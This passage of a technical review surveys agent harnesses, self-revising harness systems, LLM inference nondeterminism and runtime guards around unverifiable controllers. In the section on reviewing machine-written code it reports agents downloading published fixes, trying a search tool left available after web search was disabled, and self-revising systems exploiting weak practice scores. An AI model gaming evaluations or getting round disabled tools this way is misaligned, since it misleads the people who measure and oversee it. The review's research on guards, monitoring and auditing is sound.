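| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

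The changed instruction raised the average score by 1.37 to 7.29 points and the cost by 2% to 52%. Stopping may have led the model to reconsider a bad approach, or may simply have made it reason more. Rodionov could not separate these explanations. With GPT-5.6-sol at extra high effort, the score rose by 6.5 points for only 2% more cost, so extra computation is unlikely to explain all of that gain. But each average comes from at most three runs, so chance may account for some of the differences.

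Rodionov developed the instruction while working on ARC-AGI-3, so AGI Maze is a fairer test of whether it helps in general. On AGI Maze, the instruction raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points, and lowered it by 0.20 points in the eighth. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, the changes ranged from −1.50 to +2.25 points, a difference of at most two tasks. GPT-5.6-sol completed about 84% to 87% of the tasks with either instruction.

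These results are good evidence that one harness can serve very different environments, but they don't show that the task-specific engineering disappeared. Every ARC-AGI-3 game came with the same description, which stated that the games are deterministic and that later levels usually extend earlier ones, explained what each button commonly does, and advised the player to look at the pictures as well as the data. Rodionov treats this text as part of the environment and holds it fixed, which makes the comparison between agents fair. But anyone using the agent in a new domain would have to write a similar description, and its quality would presumably affect the score.

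### A rule the agent already had

The harness built for ARC-AGI-3 scored higher than the general agent with both models. It sorted observations by level and attempt, determined when to restart a lost game, and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked. It contained no solutions or extra rules of the games. The general agent had the same information and could organise its notes in the same way.

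To find out what made the difference, Rodionov moved the decision to reset from the model to the script. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who loses a level can restart it with a reset, which uses up an action. The description already included advice to reset only after losing. In the new version, Rodionov instructed Codex to report a lost game instead of resetting. The script then reset the level and resumed the conversation.

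The scripted reset recovered between about 34% and 60% of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised harness. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, for example, Stop-and-report scored 34.9 and the specialised harness scored 53.2, and the reset gained 11.1 of the 18.3 points between them.

The script contained no information that the agent had not been given, so the result does not fit Feigenbaum's argument that specialised programs win because they contain more knowledge. It suggests that an agent can be given a useful rule and still apply it unreliably, a problem that more documentation would not fix.

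Differences in cost make this explanation less certain. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the version with scripted resets cost three times as much as Stop-and-report, so it may have scored higher because it did more reasoning. But getting further in a game also raises the cost, because the agent goes on to play more of it. The results for GPT-5.6-sol are easier to interpret because the scripted reset closed a third to a half of the gap while raising the cost by only 5% to 11%.

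Moving a rule into code also makes it easier to guarantee. An engineer can read the script and confirm that it resets every lost game reported to it, but if the rule is only in the prompt, the engineer has to measure how often the model follows it. Rodionov's version guarantees only these resets after a loss. The ban on other resets was still an instruction in the prompt, and the software would have accepted one. The fixed rule may also be worse in some cases, since a capable agent could save actions by restarting a hopeless attempt before losing it.

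As expected from Sutton's argument, the specialised harness's lead over Stop-and-report fell from 18.3 points with the weakest configuration to 6.9 with the strongest. But the strongest configuration had little room left to improve. The specialised harness removed 28% of the shortfall from a perfect score with the weakest configuration and 76% with the strongest, so the specialised code became more useful for someone who mainly wants to eliminate the remaining mistakes.

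### When practice lowers scores

A general agent might make up for the missing control code by practising. Rodionov tested this in AGI Maze by having the agent play seven tutorial labyrinths with the map visible, then a target labyrinth with the map hidden. The agent kept its notes and conversation throughout.

An agent scored zero for a labyrinth it did not solve. Otherwise its score was

score = 100 × min{1, (0.7m / a)²}

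where a is the number of actions it took and m is the benchmark's reference budget. If the budget is 100 actions, solving the labyrinth in 70 or fewer scores 100, solving it in 100 scores 49, and solving it in 140 scores 25. The table gives the averages over 106 target labyrinths.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Baseline after tutorials | Stop-and-report | Stop-and-report after tutorials |
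|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 50.9 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 63.3 | 58.4 | 66.7 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 60.4 | 62.6 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 69.4 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 73.3 |

The tutorials lowered the score in five of the eight comparisons, including all four with GPT-5.5, and raised the total cost by a factor of 1.5 to 3.6. Habits formed with a visible map may not suit a hidden one, but Rodionov did not test this explanation. AERA's designers also expected experience to help, and they gave their system a way to discard models that stopped predicting well. Codex had only a longer conversation, and nothing required it to check which lessons still applied.

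### Harnesses and stronger models

Coding provides much more evidence about whether harnesses matter less as models improve. A common test is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problems from Python projects. The agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In the results that Guo and colleagues collected, scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 they ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%.

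This comparison is weak evidence that the harness has become much less important. The two ranges don't include the same harnesses. The later range also mixes models, since the 73.2% comes from Opus 4 and the other two results come from the newer Opus 4.5. In the earlier range, the 33.6% comes from a run labelled June 2024, and the other harnesses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored between 49.0% and 53.6%. Without that run, the earlier range is about as narrow as the later one.

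Comparing the same two harnesses across models is more informative. OpenHands gives the model a file editor, a web browser and other tools, while mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code and provides little more than a command line. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that OpenHands led by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Guo and colleagues' table, its lead was 5.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.8 with Opus 4.5. The last figure may be too low, because mini-SWE-agent had extended reasoning switched on. At a medium setting it scored 74.4%, which would have left OpenHands about three points ahead, so the lead still shrinks with newer models.

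Whether a more elaborate harness helps weak or strong models more depends on the task. Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, which is more elaborate. OpenCode helped weak models most when the task was to repair reported problems. On open-ended tasks such as writing a whole program, it could help strong models more, apparently because only they could use its extra features reliably.

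When parts were added to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, the steadiest gains came from better file tools and helpers for specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. General helpers for stages like "architecture design" could lower the score, and so could compressing the agent's history.

Guo and colleagues found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 varied widely between harnesses, even with models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59.4% and 80.2%. But these are leaderboard entries from different teams, which could use very different amounts of computation. With Opus 4.6, the best harness typically used 755,000 input tokens per attempt, compared with 79,000 for a simpler one that scored 62.9%.

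#### A comparison with repeated runs

None of these comparisons measures how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same agent. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this by running seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeating many of the runs. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Each harness scored highest with some models.

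With Claude Opus 5.5, the most recent model in the study, a harness with a single tool did nearly as well as two full commercial-grade products. The three harnesses scored between 93.1% and 95.1% on 391 tasks, and Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest in every run.

Differences between harnesses were larger with particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others, in a test where it failed to continue answers that had reached a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A harness that works well with one model can therefore do badly with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that, with the model held fixed, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The choice of harness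 may thus affect cost more than the success rate.

#### General and specialised harnesses

Liu and Han compared harnesses that all work on any software project. They showed that an elaborate general harness adds little to a strong model on this kind of task, but they did not test code written for one domain, which Rodionov found useful.

Evidence on specialised code is mixed. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) examined agents that build machine-learning systems. With capable models, adding search trees or splitting the work between planners and workers gave little benefit over a plain coding session and often made results worse. The paper explicitly draws a parallel with Sutton. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) cites similar evidence that some prompting techniques can become less useful or harmful with stronger models.

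These findings may be compatible with Rodionov's. A search tree dictates how the model reasons through a problem, and a strong model's own approach may work better. The reset rule only replaces a routine decision that the model sometimes gets wrong. If this distinction is right, code for routine decisions should stay useful for longer, but nobody has tested this directly across several domains.

### Harnesses that programs write

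Language models can now write task-specific harnesses, so developers may not have to choose between using a general harness and writing a specialized one themselves. The model's parameters stay fixed while a program repeatedly runs the current harness on practice tasks, gives a language model the records of what went wrong, and tests the revised code.

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a harness, a program that can call a model and some tools but has no strategy for using them. The model that revises the harness may change only functions that ran during the failed attempts, and may add a few new ones. It works on several failures at once, which encourages repairs that apply to more than one task. A revision is kept only if the harness solves at least as many of 50 held-out tasks as the last accepted version.

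On a set of website tasks, the resulting harness succeeded about 45% of the time with each of three models, ranging from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. An ordinary agent, which uses the model to choose every step, succeeded 30.0% of the time with the largest model and 6.7% with the smallest. With the middle-sized model, the harness made 1.8 model calls per task and the ordinary agent made 22.3.

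The finished harness was highly task-specific, with separate code for shopping, Reddit and map sites, but the procedure for producing it was general. Some of the gain may also have come from a stronger model's knowledge in the code, since GPT-5.6-terra wrote the code for the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, at least in the tests where Li and colleagues removed parts of the method.

In *ADIAS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same model to design the harness and to act in it. Their system keeps a list of recurring faults, with the evidence for each, the repairs tried and their results. In one crafting game, the agent kept failing because it wrote "get quartz" where the game required "get 1 quartz". ADIAS identified the fault and kept the repair in later versions.

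After ten rounds of revision in each of five environments, ADIAS averaged 78.4, compared with 52.2 for a hand-designed agent and 62.6 for the best rival method. The hand-designed agent was a standard loop of reasoning and acting with a memory, so the result doesn't show that ADIAS would beat an expert who worked on each environment. The margin was small on the customer-service test (81.3 to 75.0). Both scores are multiples of 1/32 after rounding, which suggests a difference of two tasks out of 32.

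ADIAS begins by searching the web for information about the task, including likely mistakes and useful techniques. Without this search, its average on three of the environments fell from 88.8 to 72.9. Some of its domain knowledge therefore comes from what people have already published, which would not be available in a domain that nobody has written about.

#### Programs that improve their own improver

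In these two systems, people wrote the procedure that revises the harness. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. Each agent is a program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself. The method keeps an archive of earlier versions and builds new ones from those that did well. It derives from Schmidhuber's idea of the Gödel machine, but uses test scores instead of requiring a proof.

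Zhang and colleagues first let the system practise predicting which research papers a conference would accept and writing rewards for a simulated robot. They then moved it to a new domain, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the practised version typically produced a grader that scored 0.63, while the original version's grader typically scored zero. Transferring only the part that does the rewriting produced almost the same gain, 0.62.

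This is a more demanding form of domain independence than AERA's experiments tested, because something learned in two domains helped in another. But the starting score of zero is misleading, because the first graders failed by not giving their answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. The benefit of earlier practice also shrank over time. When Zhang and colleagues let the rewriting part keep improving for 200 rounds, the system scored 0.64 with earlier practice and 0.61 without it, not a significant difference.

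The system could not change the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which versions to build on. AERA's designers protected its motivations from change for a similar reason. People still decide what counts as success in each domain and must supply enough practice tasks to measure it.

### Reviewing code that nobody wrote

Machine-written control code is easier to inspect than a trained network because people can read it, run each function separately and measure which lines their tests have executed. But aircraft software standards also require every line to trace back to a requirement, whereas these lines were written in response to failures in practice tasks. ADIAS's list of faults helps a reviewer by giving a reason for each change, but it doesn't establish that the change is safe in situations the practice tasks didn't cover.

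Automatic tests catch some bad revisions. When Li and colleagues removed the check on held-out tasks, success on those tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16%, because later repairs damaged earlier abilities. But a check with 50 tasks can miss rare failures. If a revision breaks one task in a hundred, there is about a 61% chance (0.99^50) that it breaks none of the 50. The check also compares only totals, so a revision that fixes two tasks and breaks one will pass. That may be acceptable for finding information on websites, but not if the broken task is the one that prevents an unauthorised payment.

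Revising the code can also raise its test score without making it better at the job. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Rodionov had disabled web search, but in 15 of 8,424 runs the agent tried another search tool that was still available. A program that revises a harness to raise its score could build such a shortcut into the harness permanently. Zhang and colleagues hid the final test tasks, which prevents the system from copying the answers, but they acknowledge that it can still exploit weaknesses in the practice score.

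The pace of change makes human review harder. A note written by one of the hyperagents records that a revision had made it accept 94% of the papers it reviewed, and that its accuracy had fallen to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. The system detected and corrected this, but the experiment ran for 100 rounds, and few organisations could review every version. Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them. They ran theirs in isolated containers and recorded every change. Li and colleagues also say that real use would require isolation, explicit permissions and validation of the generated code.

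Developers can avoid part of the problem by letting the harness change only before deployment, then freezing it, reviewing the final version and testing it on tasks that were not used to develop it. Remote Agent's managers took a similar view when they declined to send a patch that had been tested for only one night. Reviewers of the harness would need to know the domain well enough to say what the code must never do, so checking it would require some of the expert work saved by having the machine write it. Even with the harness frozen, the language model inside it may answer the same question differently the next time.

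## Making a language model's output repeatable

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the program always pick the most likely token. Even then, the same prompt often gets different answers. The network's weights are fixed, but the arithmetic changes slightly with how busy the server is.

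### How a busy server changes an answer

Computers round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result, as it could for the collision avoidance networks. For example, (10^20 − 10^20) + 0.1 gives 0.1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 0.1) gives 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example of eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

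Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's cores finish their shares of a sum can't be the main reason a language model's output varies, although many people had blamed it. Running a language model usually involves no operation that depends on which core finishes first, and repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gives exactly the same result each time.

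The batch, which is the group of users' requests that a server processes together, varies in size with the number of people using the server. Each operation runs as a small program called a kernel, and kernels divide the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers that a kernel must add for one request. If the request is alone, two processing units share the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, each unit has enough to do without sharing, so a single unit adds a, b, c and d in order.

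Suppose the processor keeps three significant digits and the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding them in order gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time. Adding them in pairs gives 1000 and 8, and their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010. The server's load can change how numbers are grouped, so one user's result can depend on whether other people are using the server. The server's output is still repeatable if its input includes everyone's requests, but no single user can see or control all of them.

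Such small differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 to come next and "butter" 0.499. A tiny numerical change can reverse their order. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs in all four models tested, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed.

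When one token changes, the model generates the rest of its answer from different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers to 350 requests run one at a time with the answers to the same requests run on a busy server. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost completely after the first difference.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, and in general the effect on accuracy may be small. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server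 load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Other tests have found larger effects. Zhao and colleagues cite repeated runs of hosted models in which the best and worst scores on a task differed by up to 70%.

### Fixing the order of addition

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. One of them handles attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel splits the earlier tokens into as many parts as are needed to keep the processor busy, so 1,000 tokens might become, for example, four parts of 250. The new kernel always uses parts of 256, so it splits them into three parts of that size and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

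These kernels are slower because they can't switch to the fastest method for each batch. In a test with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention, which is still 61.5% longer than with the usual software. Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that adding similar kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, slowed it by 34.35% on average.

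### Paying only where it matters

With batch-invariant kernels, every request in a batch slows down even if only one needs an exact repeat. Gond and colleagues measured this with 11 requests at once. SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode but only 415 in its repeatable mode. Their own system, LLM-42, reached 911 when one of the 11 requests needed repeatability. For such a request, it works as follows:

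1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way, in whatever batch happens to be running.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones and continues from there.

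This is practical because a model can check many tokens at once much faster than it can generate them one by one, and mismatches are rare. In the worst test, the server regenerated 11% of the tokens.

Other designs keep the batch size fixed. Most ordinary kernels treat every position in a batch alike, so a request gets the same result as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then fills the batch up to a fixed size with dummy requests while it generates the answers. For 32 requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. *BlockLock* (2026) uses a fixed batch of 256 places. With few users, a server spends most of its computation on empty places.

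Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but outputs vary because the software switches between kernels as the load changes. Detent fixes the few values that determine the choice. Xin and colleagues found that Detent took 4% to 17% longer per token than the usual software, while the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They also adapted LLM-42 to the same software for comparison. When only 2% of requests needed exact repeats, LLM-42's typical response still took 15% to 20% longer than Detent's, although Detent made every response repeatable. LLM-42 was slightly faster at processing long documents in bulk if at most 20% of them needed exact repeats.

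The slowdown from making output repeatable has therefore shrunk a lot in just over a year, but Detent has to be tuned to the expected traffic. In one test, settings chosen for short chats made the server take four times as long on long documents.

### What the repeatable modes guarantee

Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt that began the same way. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes altered the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. With Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave identical scores in every comparison. With Gemma 3-4B, the special modes of both vLLM and SGLang gave different scores in some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM's did so in all 90 that involved different chunks. Different scores don't always change the text, but a mode that works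 for one model may not work for another.

Qin and colleagues built a system called Vosti and used software to check their proof that its output is repeatable. The proof shows that each kernel gets the same inputs for the same text, however the server schedules its work, and performs the same operations on them in the same order. It still relies on some unverified software, such as the compiler that turns the kernels into machine code. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's repeatable ones.

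All these guarantees hold only while the model, hardware and software stay the same. A customer of a hosted model controls none of them, and a provider can change the model without changing its name. New kernels can also break a guarantee, and language models now write some of these kernels. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. Checking for batch invariance while agents wrote new kernels raised the share that passed from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

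### Measuring whole agents

An agent makes many decisions in a row, so small differences have more chances to grow. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times at the models' usual sampling temperature. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so any variation came from the models.

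One measure compared the order in which two runs used their tools. If one run searches, reads and sends, and another only searches and sends, they differ by one step out of three and score 0.67. The average score was 0.87. The inputs the agents gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, agreed less, averaging 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final messages were identical.

Agents completed 90.2% of attempts correctly where the order in which they used tools was most consistent, compared with 61.2% where it was least consistent. Variation in the details had no clear connection with success. Hard tasks may cause both inconsistency and mistakes, so forcing an agent to use the same order would not necessarily make it more accurate. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

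Tool order doesn't capture whether two runs contradict each other. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that adds up the disagreements in meaning between two runs from the same starting point. A trained estimator predicts this total at every turn, before the runs finish.

An agent with a repeatable model can still behave differently from run to run if its surroundings change. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay with a frozen environment. A recording of the tools' earlier replies won't include an answer to a new request from the agent, so someone has to decide in advance how the replay should handle such requests.

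### Fixed steps and programs written once

Developers can also reduce variation by leaving the model fewer decisions. Dhage (2026) tested this in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* with two simple tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 contract clauses. The constrained agent had to follow four fixed steps, with one permitted tool per step and a check on each result. In a stricter version, it also had to submit its plan in a set format, and the program rejected any plan that did not match the four steps. The table shows how many runs out of 100 produced exactly the most common record.

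| Task and model | Unconstrained | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91 | 93 | 98 |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79 | 68 | 100 |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42 | 55 | 100 |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 56 | 38 | 100 |

Fixed steps alone made the contract results worse, apparently because of a quirk in the measurement. The agents already used the same tools in the same order and got nearly the same results, but they worded their plans differently, for example "load_document" and "Load Document". The stricter version recorded a standard form of the plan instead of the model's own words, which removed this difference automatically. Much of the improvement is therefore in the records rather than the agents' behavior, though clean records are still useful to an auditor. The checked plans made Qwen 14% to 25% faster than with no constraints, but Gemma 41%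 to 47% slower.

An agent limited to fixed steps and tools gives up most of its generality, because a person has to choose them for every task and the agent can't add a step when a contract needs one. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest leaving the model free within a step and checking only the result. Two runs of a coding agent may then write different programs, and either is accepted if it passes the same tests and adds no forbidden dependencies. This keeps more generality, but people still have to define the checks for each process. The paper illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how well it works.

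A stricter design, called Compiled AI, uses the language model only in advance. The model writes a program, people or tests check it, and the program then runs without the model. It is as repeatable as other software and avoids the cost of calling a model each time. However, it can handle only what its code covers, so for an unfamiliar kind of invoice, the model has to write a new version, which also needs checking. The process that writes the programs remains general, as it does with machine-written harnesses.

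Even ordinary code can give different results when its environment changes. *PreAct* (2026) describes a computer-using agent that stores the steps of a task as a program and replays them later. In one task involving Chrome's browsing history, the same stored steps succeeded in only three of five attempts because the browser's state differed after each reset.

### The case for variation

Joshi and colleagues argue that exact repeatability is the wrong goal for language models. A model represents a range of possible answers, and always taking the most likely token shows only one of them. Self-consistency, for example, has a model solve a problem several times and takes the most common answer. This improves results on mathematics problems, but it can only help if the attempts differ.

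Variation also matters for measuring risk. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to 1% of requests for a certain kind of advice. A single answer at temperature zero will probably look safe, and repeating the request a thousand times will reveal nothing more. Drawing 300 independent samples gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. Joshi and colleagues report that tests with one fixed answer per prompt systematically underestimated such rare failures. They would prefer to keep the distribution of answers, or at least their meaning, stable rather than require identical text.

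This is a good argument against judging a model by one answer, but a weaker one against repeatability. A program can choose tokens at random and still be repeatable if it records the random seed. LLM-42, CoRun and Detent all support seeded sampling, so a tester could draw 300 different answers with 300 seeds and later reproduce the dangerous one. Joshi and colleagues also warn that an attacker who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can reuse it more reliably if the model always responds the same way. Recording seeds doesn't remove that risk if the attacker can choose the seed.

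Gond and colleagues expect exact repeats to be useful for evaluations, audits and software tests, but see little reason to accept their drawbacks in creative work.

### What an exact repeat is good for

Repeatable output helps engineers find faults. If an agent deletes the wrong file, engineers can restore its inputs, reproduce the failure and change one thing at a time. Without repeatability, a failure that disappears after a change may have disappeared by chance.

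They can also help with reinforcement learning, where the training software recalculates the probabilities of the tokens a model has produced. If it rounds differently from the server, it adjusts the model as if a slightly different model had written the answers. Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe already known to be unstable. With the usual software, the model's score on a mathematics contest fell from 29.2% to 8.5%, but with exactly matching arithmetic the training stayed stable. Thinking Machines Lab prevented a similar collapse with a standard statistical correction instead.

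An auditor can check whether a company really ran the model it claims to have run by rerunning recorded requests and comparing the answers, as Zhou (2026) proposes in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. The statistics are the same as for robot trials, so 299 matches with no mismatch support an upper limit of about 1% on the share of answers that would fail the check. The method works less well when reruns of the claimed model also differ, and Zhou found a 5.8-fold spread in repeatability across nine models from seven providers. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, wants audits to let outsiders rebuild the model itself, bit for bit, from its declared data and code, which is much harder than repeating an answer.

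A repeatable output can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues state that their definition of repeatability does not cover correctness, and a program that replied "yes" to every question would satisfy it. Dhage also notes that a run can be "deterministic and wrong". Repeating a run exactly also reveals little about how a model will handle new inputs. Joshi and colleagues found that models which seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the same request was reworded. An auditor could replay an agent's handling of one payment exactly and still not know whether the agent would refuse a fraudulent payment request that was worded differently.

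## Guards and checks around a controller that cannot be verified

A runtime guard is a small, trusted component that monitors a controller in operation and overrides it before it breaks a stated limit. Similarly, a few lines of ordinary code outside an agent can block every transfer to an unapproved account, even if nobody can tell whether the agent would refuse a fraudulent payment request. Engineers can read and test that code without understanding the agent.

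Guards could reduce the trade-off between generality and guarantees. A proof about a trained network no longer applies once someone retrains the network, but a proof about a guard can hold whatever the controller does, even if the controller is very large, acts partly at random and keeps learning.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, a general design for such systems, in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

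Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved that bubble sort, a slow and simple program, is correct. They also have a much faster program that is too complicated to verify. They can use both safely as follows:

1. The fast program may rearrange the items in the list, but the system prevents it from changing, adding or deleting any.
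2. A timer stops the fast program if it takes longer than its designers promised.
3. If it finishes in time, a short verified check confirms that the items are in order.
4. If it is late or fails the check, bubble sort does the job.

For 1,000 items, the check needs 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500. Without the restriction in the first step, a faulty program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1, which is in order but wrong. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that even a person could do the sorting.

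Control is harder, because there is often no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's guard instead checks whether the system would still be stable enough to recover after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine. The guard rejects any command that might leave the system unable to recover and allows the rest, including poor ones.

Sha considers the Boeing 777's two flight controllers a good example of the principle. The normal one is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which pilots had relied on for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one could keep it stable.

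Engineers still have to verify the guard and the backup. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt them, that they always run on time, and that they work despite any fault the engineers have allowed for. A learning controller that shares a computer with its guard could otherwise disable the guard by using up the memory. Timing is easier to prove because the guard and the backup consist of a short, fixed list of tasks. The scheduling proofs used for conventional software can cover these tasks if the processor always runs them before any the controller has created.

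### When a guard must brake

Suppose a vehicle with a learned controller is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The guard checks the distance every 0.2 seconds. Until the next check, the controller could accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The backup simply brakes, which slows the vehicle at 5 m/s². The guard's rule has to allow for the worst case, in which the controller accelerates as hard as it can:

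1. Before the next check, the vehicle travels up to 20 × 0.2 + ½ × 3 × 0.2² = 4.06 m.
2. By then its speed is up to 20 + 3 × 0.2 = 20.6 m/s.
3. Braking to a stop from that speed takes 20.6² / (2 × 5) = 42.44 m.
4. The total is 4.06 + 42.44 = 46.5 m.

If the obstacle is farther away than 46.5 m, the guard can leave the controller in charge for another 0.2 seconds. Otherwise it must brake immediately. In general, for a speed v, an interval t, an acceleration a and a braking rate b, the threshold is

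d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

At 10 m/s this gives only 13.3 m, so the controller can take over again once the vehicle has slowed down enough.

This rule guarantees that the vehicle won't hit the obstacle, provided that it could stop in time at the first check. The guard leaves the controller in charge only if it calculates that the vehicle will still be able to stop in time at the next check, so whenever the guard has to brake, the brakes are sufficient. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions. AERA, by contrast, respects a constraint only if its learned models predict the violation.

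The argument does depend on the brakes. Suppose the road is wet and they achieve only 4 m/s². The obstacle is just over 46.5 m away, so the guard does not intervene and the controller accelerates. At the next check, the vehicle has 42.44 m left and is travelling at 20.6 m/s. Stopping now takes 20.6² / (2 × 4) = 53 m, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at √(20.6² − 2 × 4 × 42.44), or about 9.2 m/s (33 km/h). The software worked as its engineers had proved it would, but their proof assumed stronger braking than the wet road allowed.

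Engineers could assume the lower figure from the start, but the threshold would then be 57.1 m, and on a dry road the vehicle would brake over 10 m earlier than necessary. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle stays still. If the obstacle approaches at 5 m/s, it covers 21.6 m in the 4.32 seconds before the vehicle stops, which raises the original threshold to 68.1 m.

### Shielding a learned policy

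The braking rule has one backup action and a formula that a person can derive. For more complicated problems, a computer can work out in advance which actions are safe in each state. Reinforcement learning researchers call a guard built this way a shield.

In a simple example, a cart runs on a track divided into cells, with a wall at the end. At each step, the policy can raise the speed by one, up to a maximum of three, lower it by one, or leave it unchanged. The cart then moves that number of cells. The computer first marks every state in which all choices lead to a crash on the next move. For example, a cart at speed 3 with one free cell ahead can only slow to 2, so it hits the wall.

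The computer then marks every state in which all choices lead to a crash or to a state it has already marked. For example, a crash is already unavoidable when the cart is at speed 3 with two free cells before the wall, because slowing to 2 uses up both cells and slowing to 1 at the next step still hits the wall. The computer repeats this until it finds no more states to mark, so every remaining state has at least one safe choice.

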